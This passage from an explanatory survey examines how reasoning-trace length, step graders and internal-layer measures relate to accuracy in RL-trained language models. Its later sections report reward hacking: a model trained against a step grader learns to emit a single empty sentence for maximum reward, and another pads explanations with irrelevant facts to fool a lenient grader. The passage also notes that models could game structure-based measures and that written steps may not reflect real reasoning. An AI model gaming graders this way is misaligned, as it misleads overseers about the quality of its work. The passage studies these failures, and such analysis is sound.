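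GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which can strengthen the effect of the length term even more. Suppose a model gives four wrong answers, with 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens. With a correctness reward alone, all four advantages are zero. Adding the length bonus changes them to −1.34, −0.45, +0.45 and +1.34, so training favours the longest wrong answer only because it is longest. Because of the division, a bonus a thousand times smaller would give the same advantages.

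A right answer in the group only partly solves the problem. The table shows the advantages for a group with one right answer and three failures, one of which reached the length limit.

| Answer | Correctness only | With length bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Right, 1,000 tokens | +1.73 | +1.21 |
| Wrong, 2,000 tokens | −0.58 | −1.21 |
| Wrong, 3,000 tokens | −0.58 | −0.74 |
| Unfinished at 6,144 tokens | −0.58 | +0.74 |

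Training would make the unfinished trace more likely, though it never reached an answer. A smaller bonus would help in a mixed group like this one, but not in the group of four wrong answers.

Often every answer in a group is right. On MATH-500, the 1.7-billion-parameter model answered 57% of the questions correctly in all 64 samples, and the 8-billion-parameter model did so for 71%. Those samples had a limit of 16,384 tokens, so the shares during training were probably lower. Still, for a large part of the training set, length may have been the only thing distinguishing the answers.

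The three models behaved much as expected from this arithmetic. Their traces quickly grew and stayed long, close to the limit in the smallest model. The share of traces with a readable final answer fell in all three models, to about 35% in the smallest and about 40% in the largest. Among the traces with an answer, accuracy hardly changed.

### How much the token limit explains

The limit explains most of the missing answers. Before training, the models averaged about 5,000 tokens on MATH-500 when they had plenty of room. With a limit of 6,144, almost any method that made them write much more would have produced unfinished traces.

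It also makes the steady accuracy among finished answers hard to interpret. If the traces that still finished were mostly on easier questions, accuracy among them should have risen, so steady accuracy could mean that the model did worse on questions of equal difficulty.

The researchers also tested the trained models with a limit of 16,384 tokens, which gives better evidence. On some questions, the 4-billion-parameter model wrote about 6,500 tokens more than before, an increase larger than the whole training limit, but accuracy didn't consistently improve. Among questions that the original model sometimes solved, accuracy rose on some and fell on others. It barely changed on the hardest questions and tended to fall slightly on the easiest.

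Training with a higher limit might still have given a different result, because these models were never trained to use 10,000 tokens well. But a higher limit doesn't always help. Yeo and colleagues compared context windows of 4,000, 8,000 and 16,000 tokens under the cosine reward, with the same number of training samples. The 8,000-token window performed best, and they suspect that a model needs more training to make use of a larger one.

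To find out what the added tokens contained, *To Think or Not to Think* counted sentences with words typical of repetitive reasoning. These sentences became more common later in training, especially on questions whose traces had grown most. One problem defines $a \# b$ as $a + a/b$ and asks for $6 \# 2$, which is 6 + 3 = 9. At step 37, a trace for this problem took 5,193 tokens and included another reading of the definition before returning to the same sum.

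The count probably exaggerates the increase. The researchers chose the words by reading traces from the troubled stage of training, so those words were likely to be frequent there. Some of the sentences may also be useful checks. The examples are convincing cases of padding, but the exact share of padding is uncertain.

### A length reward that improved mathematics

Xin, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Surrogate Signals from Format and Length*, got good results from a length reward without telling the model whether its answers were right. They gave 1 point for putting a valid mathematical expression in the answer box, and up to 1 more for length. The length reward peaked at half the limit of 3,072 tokens:

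$$R(x) = \begin{cases} 1 - (1 - 2x)^2 & \text{if } x \le 0.5 \\ 1 - 2(2x - 1)^2 & \text{if } x > 0.5 \end{cases}$$

where $x$ is the fraction of the limit used. An answer of 768 tokens earns 0.75 for length, one of 1,536 earns 1, and one that fills the limit loses a point. The table gives average accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks, in percent.

| Starting model | Before training | Correctness reward | Format only | Format and length |
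|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 27.1 | 43.1 | 41.0 | 43.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 36.6 | 53.0 | 51.6 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-72B | 56.2 | 64.5 | 62.6 | 62.7 |
| OctoThinker-8B (from Llama 3.1) | 18.7 | 38.7 | 30.4 | 35.7 |
| DeepSeek-Math-7B | 0.3 | 13.1 | 13.2 | 13.7 |
| Mathstral-7B | 23.6 | 32.9 | 27.7 | 31.8 |

The format reward accounts for most of the improvement. These models could already solve many of the problems but often failed to present a usable answer. Xin and colleagues describe the training as activating existing knowledge. The training hardly changed the share of problems that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved at least once in 64 attempts.

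The length reward added between 0.1 and 5.3 points to the format reward. Its lead over the correctness reward in the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model is fragile, since more than half of it comes from solving two more AIME problems. When Xin and colleagues trained the same model on a different problem set, four AIME problems accounted for the entire lead. A version of the length reward made of straight lines, with the same peak and the same values at both ends, scored 51.0%, slightly below the format reward alone. They take this as a sign that the exact shape doesn't matter, but it could equally mean that part of the curved version's gain was luck.

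Having a peak well inside the limit does seem to matter. Peaks at 40%, 50%, 60% and 80% of the limit all gave averages between 55.4% and 57.4%. With the peak at the limit, answers soon hit the limit. With the peak at 10%, answers kept shrinking, and accuracy jumped early but eventually declined. When the team used its own limit with the length reward of Chen, Min and colleagues, 52.9% of answers were unfinished by step 54.

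A peaked reward favours answers of a certain length. It gives the model no reason to write past the peak, so it applies much less pressure towards length than a bonus that rises all the way to the limit. It can still encourage padding below the peak. In one of the paper's examples, the model reaches a dead end in a problem about dog walkers, writes that it will solve the problem "step by step again", and repeats the same few lines of algebra. In a better example, about bags of coins, it tries 5, 13, 21 and 29 coins per bag until one satisfies every condition.

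Between steps 30 and 100, answers grew by 14.0% while accuracy improved by 10.5%. Xin and colleagues conclude that the added length reflects more complex reasoning. However, length and accuracy rising over the same stretch of training doesn't show that one caused the other, and DeepSeek's original graphs have the same weakness. The comparison with format-only training is stronger evidence that the length term helped, but it doesn't show what the added tokens did.

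### Penalties and the quick wrong answer

Subtracting the length term reverses the advantages in the group of four wrong answers. The 1,000-token answer now gets +1.34 and the 4,000-token answer gets −1.34, so the model learns to stop early on questions it can't yet solve.

*To Think or Not to Think* tested this penalty on the same three models. The smallest model's traces shortened gradually, then collapsed in length after about step 35, and its accuracy dropped sharply. The largest model's traces also became much shorter, but its accuracy stayed high.

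The 4-billion-parameter model at first wrote shorter traces without losing accuracy, but its average length later rose again, although the reward still penalised every token. Correct responses kept getting shorter, while incorrect ones became much longer and often contained no readable answer. The researchers suspect that the pressure to be brief had damaged the model's ability to complete a solution. GRPO's division by response length may have contributed, since it weakens the training signal against each token of a long incorrect response.

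In benchmark tests, the length penalty often raised accuracy on questions that the original model solved between a quarter and half of the time, even as traces became much shorter. The length bonus produced no such consistent gain. Neither had much effect on the hardest questions.

A developer can avoid rewarding quick wrong answers by penalising only right ones. Nohara and colleagues tested a method of this kind, called RLOO-LP, in which a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one earns

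$$1 - \alpha\,\sigma\!\left(\frac{L - \text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

The mean and standard deviation are for the lengths of right answers to the same question, and $\sigma$ is a curve that rises from 0 to 1. With the strongest penalty they used, $\alpha = 1$, a right answer of average length earns 0.50, one a standard deviation shorter earns 0.73, and one a standard deviation longer earns 0.27. Every right answer still earns more than every wrong one, and when all the answers in a group are wrong, the model has no incentive to be brief.

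Another method they tested, ALP, penalises length more heavily on questions that the model usually gets right. The reward is

$$y - \beta L \max(a, 1/G)$$

where $y$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $a$ is the model's accuracy on the question, and $G$ is the number of answers in the group. Combined with GRPO's scoring, the adjustment for difficulty has a gap. If all the answers are right, or all are wrong, the factor in front of $L$ is the same for each of them, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. The adjustment can then matter only in mixed groups.

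### Where accuracy peaks

Nohara and colleagues trained R1-Distill-1.5B with three kinds of length penalty, varying the strength of each. With all three, accuracy on four mathematics benchmarks generally rose with length, peaked at an intermediate length, and then levelled off or fell. Two programming benchmarks showed the same pattern.

The decline at long lengths remained when the team doubled the test limit to 64,000 tokens, so running out of tokens doesn't explain it. The heavily penalised models still did worse when every model got the same computing time, which let the models with short traces train for more steps. So they didn't do badly just because they had processed fewer tokens.

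The 2025 AIME was an exception for the two Qwen3 models. As their traces grew, Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 27.4% to 35.6% and Qwen3-4B-Base's rose from 13.3% to 21.5%, with no sign of a peak. Yet on the 2024 AIME, Qwen3-4B-Base was most accurate at about half of its unpenalised length. The researchers think that the 2025 problems are harder and that even the models' longest traces were too short to reach peak accuracy. If so, a penalty that seems harmless or even helpful on one set of problems could lower accuracy by several points on another set from the same competition. Each set has only 30 problems, so the difference could also come from just a few of them.

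### Why the most common answer keeps improving

Longer traces could improve the most common answer while making single answers less accurate, because average accuracy counts every sample but a vote depends only on which answer is most common. Suppose two models each answer two problems many times. On problem B, the model with shorter traces gives the right answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 40% of the time, so a vote picks a wrong answer. The model with longer traces gives the right answer more often than any other answer on both problems.

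| | Shorter traces | Longer traces |
|---|---|---|
| Right on problem A | 90% | 70% |
| Right on problem B | 30% | 45% |
| Average accuracy | 60% | 57.5% |
| Problems where the most common answer is right | 1 of 2 | 2 of 2 |
| Answers that differ from the most common one | 35% | 42.5% |

Longer traces helped on the problem where the model had favoured a wrong answer. They made results worse on the problem it already solved reliably, but not enough to change the vote.

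Answers scattered when traces were long. In most of the cases that Nohara and colleagues highlight, they also scattered when traces were very short, because the model often hadn't settled on an answer. Single answers were most accurate at trace lengths where the scatter was near its lowest.

The measurements don't show why individual long traces ended in wrong answers to questions the model usually got right. The traces might contain more mistakes, or the model might reach the right answer and then abandon it.

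### Does brevity fail as a target too?

Training for short answers can fail as badly as training for long ones, as it did with the smallest model in the Shanghai study, and it can even make answers longer. Nohara and colleagues tried a method called GFPO, in which the model wrote 16 answers to each question and learned only from the 8 shortest. They expected shorter answers, as the method's inventors had reported, but both models they tried gave longer answers than they did with no length control. Their explanation is that discarding the long answers also discards the long wrong ones, so the model never learns to avoid them.

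Using fewer tokens saves money and time whatever happens to the reasoning, so a mild length penalty is a success even if accuracy stays the same. A length bonus is worthwhile only if the extra tokens improve the answer or make it easier to check.

The correctness reward also limits shortening more than lengthening. If a length penalty removes a step that the model needs, right answers become rarer and the reward falls. A length bonus can add harmless restatements without lowering the correctness reward until the trace reaches the token limit. The protection against excessive brevity works only on questions that the model sometimes solves, and is absent when every answer in the group is wrong.

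### Letting each question choose the direction

After both fixed rewards failed, the Shanghai team looked for a way to decide between them. They sampled 64 answers per question from the untrained models and found that length was related to accuracy mainly on questions the models got right 25% to 75% of the time. On these, accuracy peaked near the average length of the right answers. Accuracy changed little with length on questions the models nearly always got right or nearly always got wrong.

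Their method, CARE, splits the 16 answers to a question into a shorter and a longer half. It adds $L/L_{\max}$ to the reward if the longer half is more accurate, subtracts it if the shorter half is more accurate, and makes no adjustment for length if the halves tie. The halves always tie when all the answers are right or all are wrong, so CARE avoids the worst case in the GRPO arithmetic.

CARE's saving in tokens is more impressive than its gain in accuracy. In the main result for the 4-billion-parameter model, CARE averaged 57.4% accuracy with 6,907 tokens per answer, compared with 54.8% and 7,767 tokens for ordinary GRPO. When results were averaged over three runs of the tests, its advantage in accuracy for this model fell to 0.7 points. The advantage was 1.7 points for the smallest model and 0.6 for the largest.

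The Shanghai team's comparison also included DAST, which sets a length budget according to a question's difficulty. Training with it made the 4-billion-parameter model 8.6 points less accurate and its answers slightly longer. The team didn't design DAST, and its inventors might have tuned it better, but the result suggests that giving more tokens to harder questions isn't a safe default.

CARE still relies on comparing freely written answers. The longer half may be worse because the model got stuck, which would make the length a symptom. Penalising length could still help if it teaches the model to avoid starts that lead to getting stuck. The comparison is also noisy because each half has only eight answers. When the researchers used only 8 of the 16 answers, they got the same direction in about three quarters of the cases where all 16 had favoured one.

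### Removing only what follows the answer

Rewards based on length count every token equally, whether it belongs to a necessary calculation or a repetition of the result. *Dynamic Rollout Editing for Reducing Overthinking in RL-Trained Reasoning Models* (Wei, Shi and colleagues, 2026) instead targets what the model writes after it has found the answer.

They first trained Qwen3-4B-Base with GRPO on correctness and format. For each trace, a program found the first sentence at which it could extract the right answer. During training, words associated with checking became more common both before and after that point. Among traces for the same question, successful ones also repeated their answer more often than unsuccessful ones. GRPO gives every token in a successful trace the same advantage, so it can reinforce the repetition along with the solution.

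The method edits such traces during training. It finds the first sentence where the right answer appears, adds a prompt for the final answer after it, and checks whether the model can finish correctly. If the model can't, the method tries the next sentence. When the model succeeds, the method deletes the rest of the reasoning and has the model write its response again. The edited trace scores 1, a correct unedited trace scores 0, and an incorrect one scores −1.

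This scoring ranks the original trace below its edited copy, so training could make the useful steps they share less likely. To prevent this, the method leaves the shared steps out of the original's update, so that it can penalise only the text after the cut.

In the long pencil trace, the cut would come soon after "276 − 40 = 236". It would remove the later rereading of the question and the final summary, but keep the second multiplication, which comes before the answer. It would also keep the early restatements, so the method can't remove all padding.

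Wei, Shi and colleagues report that the method shortened reasoning in mathematics, science questions and programming while preserving performance, and that most of the text it removed had come after the answer. This fits the idea that developers can save tokens more safely by targeting a particular kind of text than by penalising total length.

During training, a program has the right answer and can detect when the model reaches it, but in use the model has to judge this for itself. If a trace corrects a wrong result, the method keeps the correction, because the right answer appears only after the wrong one. However, a model that mainly learns to stop at its first result could skip the check that would have shown that result to be wrong.

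## Judging the reasoning by its written steps

A token count does not show what the steps in a trace are or how they connect, so researchers have tried to measure reasoning from the text itself. Most of these methods need a language model to read the trace, which adds that model's mistakes to the measurement.

### Counting abandoned steps

*What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* (Feng, Kempe and colleagues, 2025) measures how much of a trace goes into approaches that the model later abandons. Claude 3.7 Sonnet converts the trace into a graph, with a node for each distinct step and an arrow wherever one step uses another, and marks the steps that belong to abandoned attempts. The failed-step fraction is the share of nodes marked this way.

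Suppose a model has to find two numbers with a sum of 10 and a product of 21, and its trace gives this graph:

| Node | Step | Arrow from | Abandoned |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The problem | | |
| 2 | Try 1 and 9, product 9 | 1 | yes |
| 3 | Try 2 and 8, product 16 | 1 | yes |
| 4 | Use algebra instead: $x(10 - x) = 21$ | 1 | |
| 5 | $x^2 - 10x + 21 = 0$ | 4 | |
| 6 | $(x - 3)(x - 7) = 0$ | 5 | |
| 7 | $x$ is 3 or 7 | 6 | |
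| 8 | The numbers are 3 and 7 | 7 | |

Two of the eight nodes are pink, so the fraction is 0.25. "Failed" here means abandoned rather than wrong. Both abandoned steps are correct, and the next pair on the list would have been the answer. A trace with wrong factors and no backtracking would have a fraction of zero.

Feng and colleagues tested ten models, including DeepSeek-R1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-OSS-120B, on 300 competition mathematics questions and on GPQA Diamond. Each model wrote 16 traces per question. To remove the effect of difficulty, they subtracted each question's average from every measurement before calculating correlations. For most models, shorter traces and traces with less review (text that checks or restates earlier work) were more accurate. In mathematics, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's traces with more review were more accurate. A lower failed-step fraction correlated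 with higher accuracy in all ten models, on both sets of questions.

The graphs also give a measure of reasoning depth, which is the number of arrows on the shortest path from the problem to the answer. In the example, the depth is five. On the mathematics questions, nearly all the models were more accurate when their traces were deeper, though most were less accurate when their traces were longer.

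The failed-step fraction was also the best of the three main measures for choosing among answers. With 64 answers to each problem on the 2025 AIME, picking the one with the lowest fraction raised accuracy by roughly 5% to 13% over a random pick. Picking the shortest answer, or the one with the least review, usually helped less. On another set of competition questions, picking a Qwen model's shortest trace reduced accuracy to zero. Feng and colleagues suspect that the Qwen models had seen those questions in training. Another possible explanation is that the shortest traces were broken or nearly empty.

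They describe the selection results as causal evidence, but confusion about a problem could cause both the abandoned attempts and the wrong answer. Their editing experiment comes closer to a causal test. They took 240 traces that had ended in wrong answers, cut each off just after an abandoned branch, and had the model continue from there eight times. They repeated this with the branch deleted, and again with the branch replaced by a short summary. The table gives the accuracy of the continuations in percent.

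| Model and branch | Branch kept | Branch deleted | Branch summarised |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, first branch | 20.9 | 29.4 | 28.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1, last branch | 9.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, first branch | 28.1 | 36.4 | 29.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, last branch | 16.5 | 27.3 | 25.2 |

Feng and colleagues conclude that an abandoned branch keeps biasing the model after it backtracks. This is plausible, but the choice of traces exaggerates the effect. Every trace had ended in a wrong answer, so returning to an earlier point would probably have helped even if the branch did no harm. Wang and colleagues had already found that the more of a wrong trace they kept, the worse the model did when it continued. Deleting equally long successful passages from the same traces, instead of the abandoned branches, would show how much of the gain comes from going back.

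A model under pressure to lower its failed-step fraction could do so without reasoning better. If it added eight steps to the algebra in the example, the fraction would fall from 0.25 to 0.125. It could also stick to its first approach, right or wrong, or leave out phrases such as "use algebra instead" that mark a change of plan. The experiments don't show how likely this is, because nobody had trained the ten models on the measure.

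### How concentrated the argument is

*Reasoning Structure of Large Language Models* (Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues, 2026) uses logic puzzles because a program can check many of the claims in a trace. Its detailed analysis covers Tents, in which the player places tents next to trees on a grid. GPT-5.2 extracts the claims from a trace, and a smaller model links each claim to the earlier ones it follows from.

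Their measure, flow efficiency, treats the argument as a flow through this graph. One unit of flow starts out divided equally among the claims that don't follow from anything earlier. Each claim passes on whatever it receives, split equally among the claims that follow from it. If $p(v)$ is claim $v$'s share of all the flow that passes through the graph's claims, the efficiency $\eta$ is

$$H = -\sum_{v} p(v)\log p(v), \qquad \eta = \frac{\log|V| - H}{\log|V| - \log|C^*|}$$

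where $|V|$ is the number of claims in the trace and $|C^*|$ is the smallest number of claims that states the solution. The entropy $H$ is highest when the flow spreads evenly over all the claims. An efficiency near 1 means that a few claims carry most of the flow.

The simplest graph below shows a puzzle whose solution consists of two claims. Two observations lead to the first solution claim, which leads to the second. Each observation has 0.5 units and each solution claim has 1, so the shares are 1/6, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/3. This gives $H = 1.33$, and since $\log 4 = 1.39$, the efficiency is 0.057 / 0.693, or 0.08.

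| Graph | Claims | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| Two observations, then the two solution claims | 4 | 0.08 |
| The same, plus an unused conclusion from each observation | 6 | 0.04 |
| The first graph, plus four unneeded observations cited as support for the first solution claim | 8 | 0.28 |

The measure works as intended in the second row, where detours halve the score. The third row shows that a model could inflate its score by citing irrelevant facts. Four of them more than triple the score, provided that the model drawing the graph includes them as premises.

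In 85 traces that solved Tents puzzles, efficiency had a correlation of −0.05 with token count and +0.33 with accuracy, which here means the share of a trace's claims that were correct. Token count had a correlation of −0.58 with accuracy, probably because the puzzles differed in difficulty. Longer traces also had more checking relative to the claims that supported the solution.

The correlation of −0.05 pools three models that behaved differently. Efficiency fell as token count increased in DeepSeek V3.2 and Qwen3-235B, with correlations of about −0.40, and rose slightly in Kimi K2, at +0.18. Only the Qwen3 correlation was statistically significant. When Berdoz and colleagues looked at each model separately, the link between efficiency and accuracy was also significant only in Qwen3. The results support the view that length and structure are different, but they don't show that the two are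 unrelated within a given model.

Checks on the method gave mixed results. Five other language models extracted graphs with the same overall trends. The researchers examined 200 of the inferences by hand and found that 75.5% were fully correct and most of the rest lacked a premise. Ten failed traces had less than half the efficiency of solved traces from puzzles of the same sizes.

### Where the right answer first appears

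*Does Your Reasoning Model Implicitly Know When to Stop Thinking?* (Huang, Xia and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler measure that needs no graph. It splits a trace into steps at the line breaks, finds the first step that contains the right answer, and divides that step's number by the total number of steps. A ratio of 1 means the answer first appears in the last step, and a ratio of 0.5 means the model wrote half of its steps after reaching the answer.

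In each of the three models tested on MATH-500 (R1-Distill-1.5B, DeepScaleR and Qwen3-8B), more than half of the correct responses continued past the first appearance of the answer. In one example, the model reached the answer after 500 tokens and then wrote another 452.

The pencil traces show the limits of this ratio. If each sentence counts as a step, the long trace reaches 236 in sentence 16 of 25, a ratio of 0.64, and the short trace reaches it in sentence 2 of 3, a ratio of 0.67. The scores are almost the same because the long trace has a lot of padding before the answer, which raises its ratio. The short trace scores below 1 only because it states its result at the end, so a count of responses that continue past the answer includes some with no wasted steps.

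The measure also depends on hindsight, since the model isn't told in advance which result is right. And a short answer such as 3 may appear in a trace before the model has worked it out.

Training gives better evidence that many of the later steps were unnecessary. Huang and colleagues built a search that extends several partial traces at once and keeps the ones to which the model assigns the highest average probability. They used this search to produce two of the eight answers in each GRPO group. R1-Distill-7B then got 93.0% on MATH-500 with 2,141 tokens per answer, compared with 92.0% and 3,219 tokens after ordinary GRPO. Fewer responses continued past the answer, and the average ratio rose. The search may also have removed padding before the answer, so we can't attribute the whole saving to earlier stopping.

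### Grading each step

The failed-step fraction and the position of the answer don't show whether the steps are correct. Even a solution with the right final answer can contain a wrong step. In *ProcessBench* (2024), a collection of 3,400 solutions that people checked for errors, 32.2% of the solutions with correct answers to OlympiadBench problems had a wrong step. For the harder Omni-MATH problems, 51.8% did.

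In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) at OpenAI trained a process reward model, which grades each step of a solution. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to MATH problems as positive, negative or neutral, stopping at the first mistake in each solution. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4 to predict these labels. When picking the best of many solutions to each problem, the model chose a correct one for 78.2% of 500 test problems, more than a majority vote or a grader trained only on final answers.

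The score of a whole solution was the predicted probability that every step is correct, calculated by multiplying the probabilities for the individual steps. This penalises longer solutions. If the grader gives every sentence of the pencil traces a probability of 0.99, the short trace scores 0.97 and the long one 0.78, although neither contains a mistake. Other graders use the lowest step score or the last one.

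A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (2026) instructs the model to read from the beginning, check that each step follows from the earlier ones, and stop at the first error.

Many graders are much better at accepting correct steps than at catching wrong ones. Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models*, list these results, in percent, on a benchmark called PRMBench:

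| Grader | Correct steps accepted | Wrong steps caught |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-PRM-7B | 95.4 | 30.7 |
| ReasonEval-7B | 95.5 | 21.2 |
| ThinkPRM-7B | 83.3 | 50.9 |
| GenPRM-7B | 52.3 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4o as judge | 82.9 | 58.2 |

They trace the leniency partly to the training data. In OpenAI's labelled set, 73.1% of the steps are correct but only 14.2% of the solutions are, so a grader that usually accepts a step will usually be right.

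Accepting wrong work does more damage than rejecting correct work when the grader selects answers. Suppose a share $p$ of a model's answers is right, and a grader accepts every right answer and a share $\alpha$ of the wrong ones. However many answers the model samples, the chance that an accepted answer is right can't exceed

$$\frac{p}{p + (1-p)\alpha}$$

With $p = 0.3$ and $\alpha = 0.2$, the ceiling is 68%. A grader that rejects half the right answers but never accepts a wrong one has no such ceiling, because with enough samples it will eventually accept a right answer. Agrawal and colleagues prove this for graders that only accept or reject. A grader with finer scores could do better by ranking the answers it accepts.

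Newer models make both kinds of mistake on harder material. In *AdvancedMathBench* (2026), GPT-5.5 at a very high effort setting rejected 95 valid proofs and accepted 112 invalid ones. Intern-S2-Preview-35B, an open-weight model, rejected only 17 valid proofs but accepted 251 invalid ones. Most of the accepted invalid proofs had faults in the overall argument, which are hard to find by checking one line at a time.

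Error rates also depend on what a benchmark counts as an error. *Hard2Verify* (2025) treats every step derived from an earlier mistake as wrong, even if the deduction itself is valid, while OpenAI's labels end at the first mistake. Benchmark labels can also be wrong. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) examined proofs that a benchmark listed as correct but AI judges had rejected. Most of the proofs rejected by GPT-5 mini or stronger models contained a serious error that the benchmark had missed.

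### Whether graders prefer long or fluent text

A step grader that gives higher scores to longer steps brings back the problem it was meant to solve. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested for this bias in *CoLD* by lengthening steps without changing their meaning, either by repeating text or by having DeepSeek-V3 rewrite them in more words. The longer versions consistently got higher scores.

They then trained a second network to estimate the part of each score that came from length, and subtracted it. When the corrected grader picked from sets of 16 solutions written by Llama-3-70B, accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 44.8% to 49.2% and the average length fell from 556 to 313. This is weaker evidence of bias than the rewriting test, because a length penalty would make even an unbiased grader pick shorter solutions, and shorter answers to the same question are often better anyway.

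In *Reward Under Attack*, Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) found almost no preference for length in two widely used graders. They had GPT-4o make solutions wordier and compared the scores, which run from 0 to 1. The average score fell by 0.01 with a Qwen grader and by 0.03 with one from Skywork. The two studies used different rewrites, and this one compared scores for whole solutions, so their results don't necessarily contradict each other. Bias towards length seems to depend on the grader rather than on step grading in general. Reward models that score whole answers also vary. *One Bias After Another* (2026) reports that an older one favours wordy answers, while newer ones can overcorrect and penalise them.

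The two graders ignored wordiness, but they did not judge logic well. When Tiwari and colleagues inserted an unfounded assumption into a solution, the Qwen grader lowered its score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork grader lowered its score by only 0.15. When they paired solutions with unrelated questions, such as a calculation of how far Jeff walks to work with a question about the length of a rope, the scores fell by only 0.32 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork.

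### Training a model to please the grader

These weaknesses matter more when a model is trained to maximise the score. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small Qwen model on AIME problems with GRPO, using only a grader's score as the reward. With a Skywork grader, the score rose from about 0.1 to over 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. They then reworded the trained model's solutions to new problems without changing the mathematics, and the average score fell from 0.641 to 0.472. The untrained model averaged 0.246, so about 43% of the gain had come from style.

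With the Qwen grader, the model learned to write only the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." This grader scores a solution by its lowest-scoring step, and a sentence with no mathematics has no mistake to penalise. The reward reached its maximum within 100 training steps, while accuracy was zero. Training a model against a step grader can therefore produce short, empty answers as well as padded ones.

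A model with 1.5 billion parameters can solve very few AIME problems, so there is almost no correct reasoning for training to reward or destroy. The experiment shows that a grader's score can rise without any gain in accuracy. It doesn't show what would happen to a stronger model, or to one whose reward also depended on the final answer.

Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, used a task where good reasoning is clearly defined. They had a 4-billion-parameter model explain decisions made by access rules, such as whether to allow or block a request. A program can list every minimal set of facts that settles such a decision, so they could calculate exactly how well an explanation cited the true reasons.

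They then trained the model against graders with known faults. One grader checked whether the cited facts were enough to settle the decision but did not penalise irrelevant ones. The model learned to cite more facts, in one case eight when only three mattered. Its score from the faulty grader reached 0.940, while its true score fell from 0.731 to 0.667. Training on the true score instead raised it to an average of 0.871. Using an AI judge instead of a program to extract the cited facts did no harm in this setting.

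The explanations that the faulty grader scored highly were of ordinary length. Their padding consisted of extra reasons, so a token count would not have revealed it. The padding might even have raised their flow efficiency, as in the third graph above.

### Steps that may not have produced the answer

All these measures use the trace as evidence of how the model reached its answer. Feng and colleagues state this as an assumption and leave it to others to test. A perfect grader could establish that every written step is correct and follows from the earlier ones, but not that the model needed any of them. There is evidence that models sometimes reach an answer before they write the reasons for it. A model that already knew the pencil answer was 236 could still write out the multiplication and the subtraction, and its trace would get the same graph and grades as the trace of a model that had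 to work the answer out.

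## Measuring reasoning inside the model and by cutting it short

To find out whether a model needed the reasoning steps it wrote, some researchers record what the model computes internally as it writes each token. Others stop the reasoning partway and check what the model would answer at that point.

### How the deep-thinking ratio works

After a transformer's last layer, a fixed matrix turns the current token's list of numbers into a probability for every possible next token. Researchers can apply the same matrix to the list from an earlier layer to estimate what the model would write if that layer were the last.

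Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, use these early predictions to judge how much work each token took. If an early layer's prediction already resembles the final one, the remaining layers changed little. If the prediction keeps changing until the late layers, they count the token as having taken more thinking. They compare layer $l$ with the last layer, $L$, by the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

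$$D_l = H\!\left(\frac{p_L + p_l}{2}\right) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_L) - \frac{1}{2}H(p_l)$$

Here $p_l$ is the prediction at layer $l$, and $H$ is entropy, which is higher when a prediction spreads its probability over more tokens. Measured in bits, $D_l$ is 0 when the two predictions are identical and 1 when they have no token in common.

A token settles at the first layer where $D_l$ is 0.5 or less. It is a deep-thinking token if that layer lies at least 85% of the way through the network. GPT-OSS-120B has 36 layers, and 0.85 × 36 = 30.6, so its deep-thinking tokens are those that settle in layers 31 to 36.

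Suppose the model is about to write either 12 or 13 and gives no probability to anything else.

| Layer | Probability of 13 | Divergence from the last layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1% | 0.72 |
| 30 | 10% | 0.53 |
| 31 | 20% | 0.40 |
| 36 | 90% | 0 |

The divergence first drops below 0.5 at layer 31, so this is a deep-thinking token. The prediction still favours 12 at that layer, so a token can settle by this measure before the model's favoured prediction changes.

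The deep-thinking ratio is the share of a trace's tokens that are deep-thinking tokens. A 1,000-token trace with 180 deep-thinking tokens has a ratio of 0.18. Adding 1,000 tokens of easy padding, all of which settle early, would double the token count but halve the ratio to 0.09.

Chen, Peng and colleagues illustrate the method with one GPT-OSS-120B answer. Words such as "and" and "is" often settled in early layers, while numbers after an equals sign and the letter of the chosen option settled late. After the answer 13 first appeared, repetitions of it surfaced in earlier and earlier layers, so restating a result should lower the ratio. Unlike the failed-step fraction, the ratio doesn't require a second model to read the trace, but it requires access to the network's layers, so outsiders can't calculate it for closed models.

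### A narrow lead over brevity

To test the ratio, Chen, Peng and colleagues used eight model variants: GPT-OSS-20B and GPT-OSS-120B at three effort settings each, a 70-billion-parameter R1-Distill model, and Qwen3-30B-Thinking. Each variant answered every question in four benchmarks 25 times: the 2024 and 2025 AIME, the 2025 HMMT competition, and GPQA Diamond. For each variant and benchmark, they sorted the answers by ratio into five equal groups and calculated the correlation between the ratio and accuracy across the groups. They did the same for length and for several measures of the model's confidence. The table shows averages over the 32 combinations of variant and benchmark.

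| Measure | Average correlation with accuracy |
|---|---|
| Deep-thinking ratio | 0.687 |
| Self-certainty (how far predictions are from uniform) | 0.605 |
| Brevity (length with its sign reversed) | 0.594 |
| Average log-probability of the tokens | 0.527 |
| Length | −0.594 |

Anyone who has seen that long answers tend to be worse can prefer short ones, which turns length's correlation of −0.594 into 0.594 for brevity. The ratio's correlation, 0.687, is only 0.093 higher. The ratio had the higher correlation in 20 of the 32 combinations, and brevity did in the other 12.

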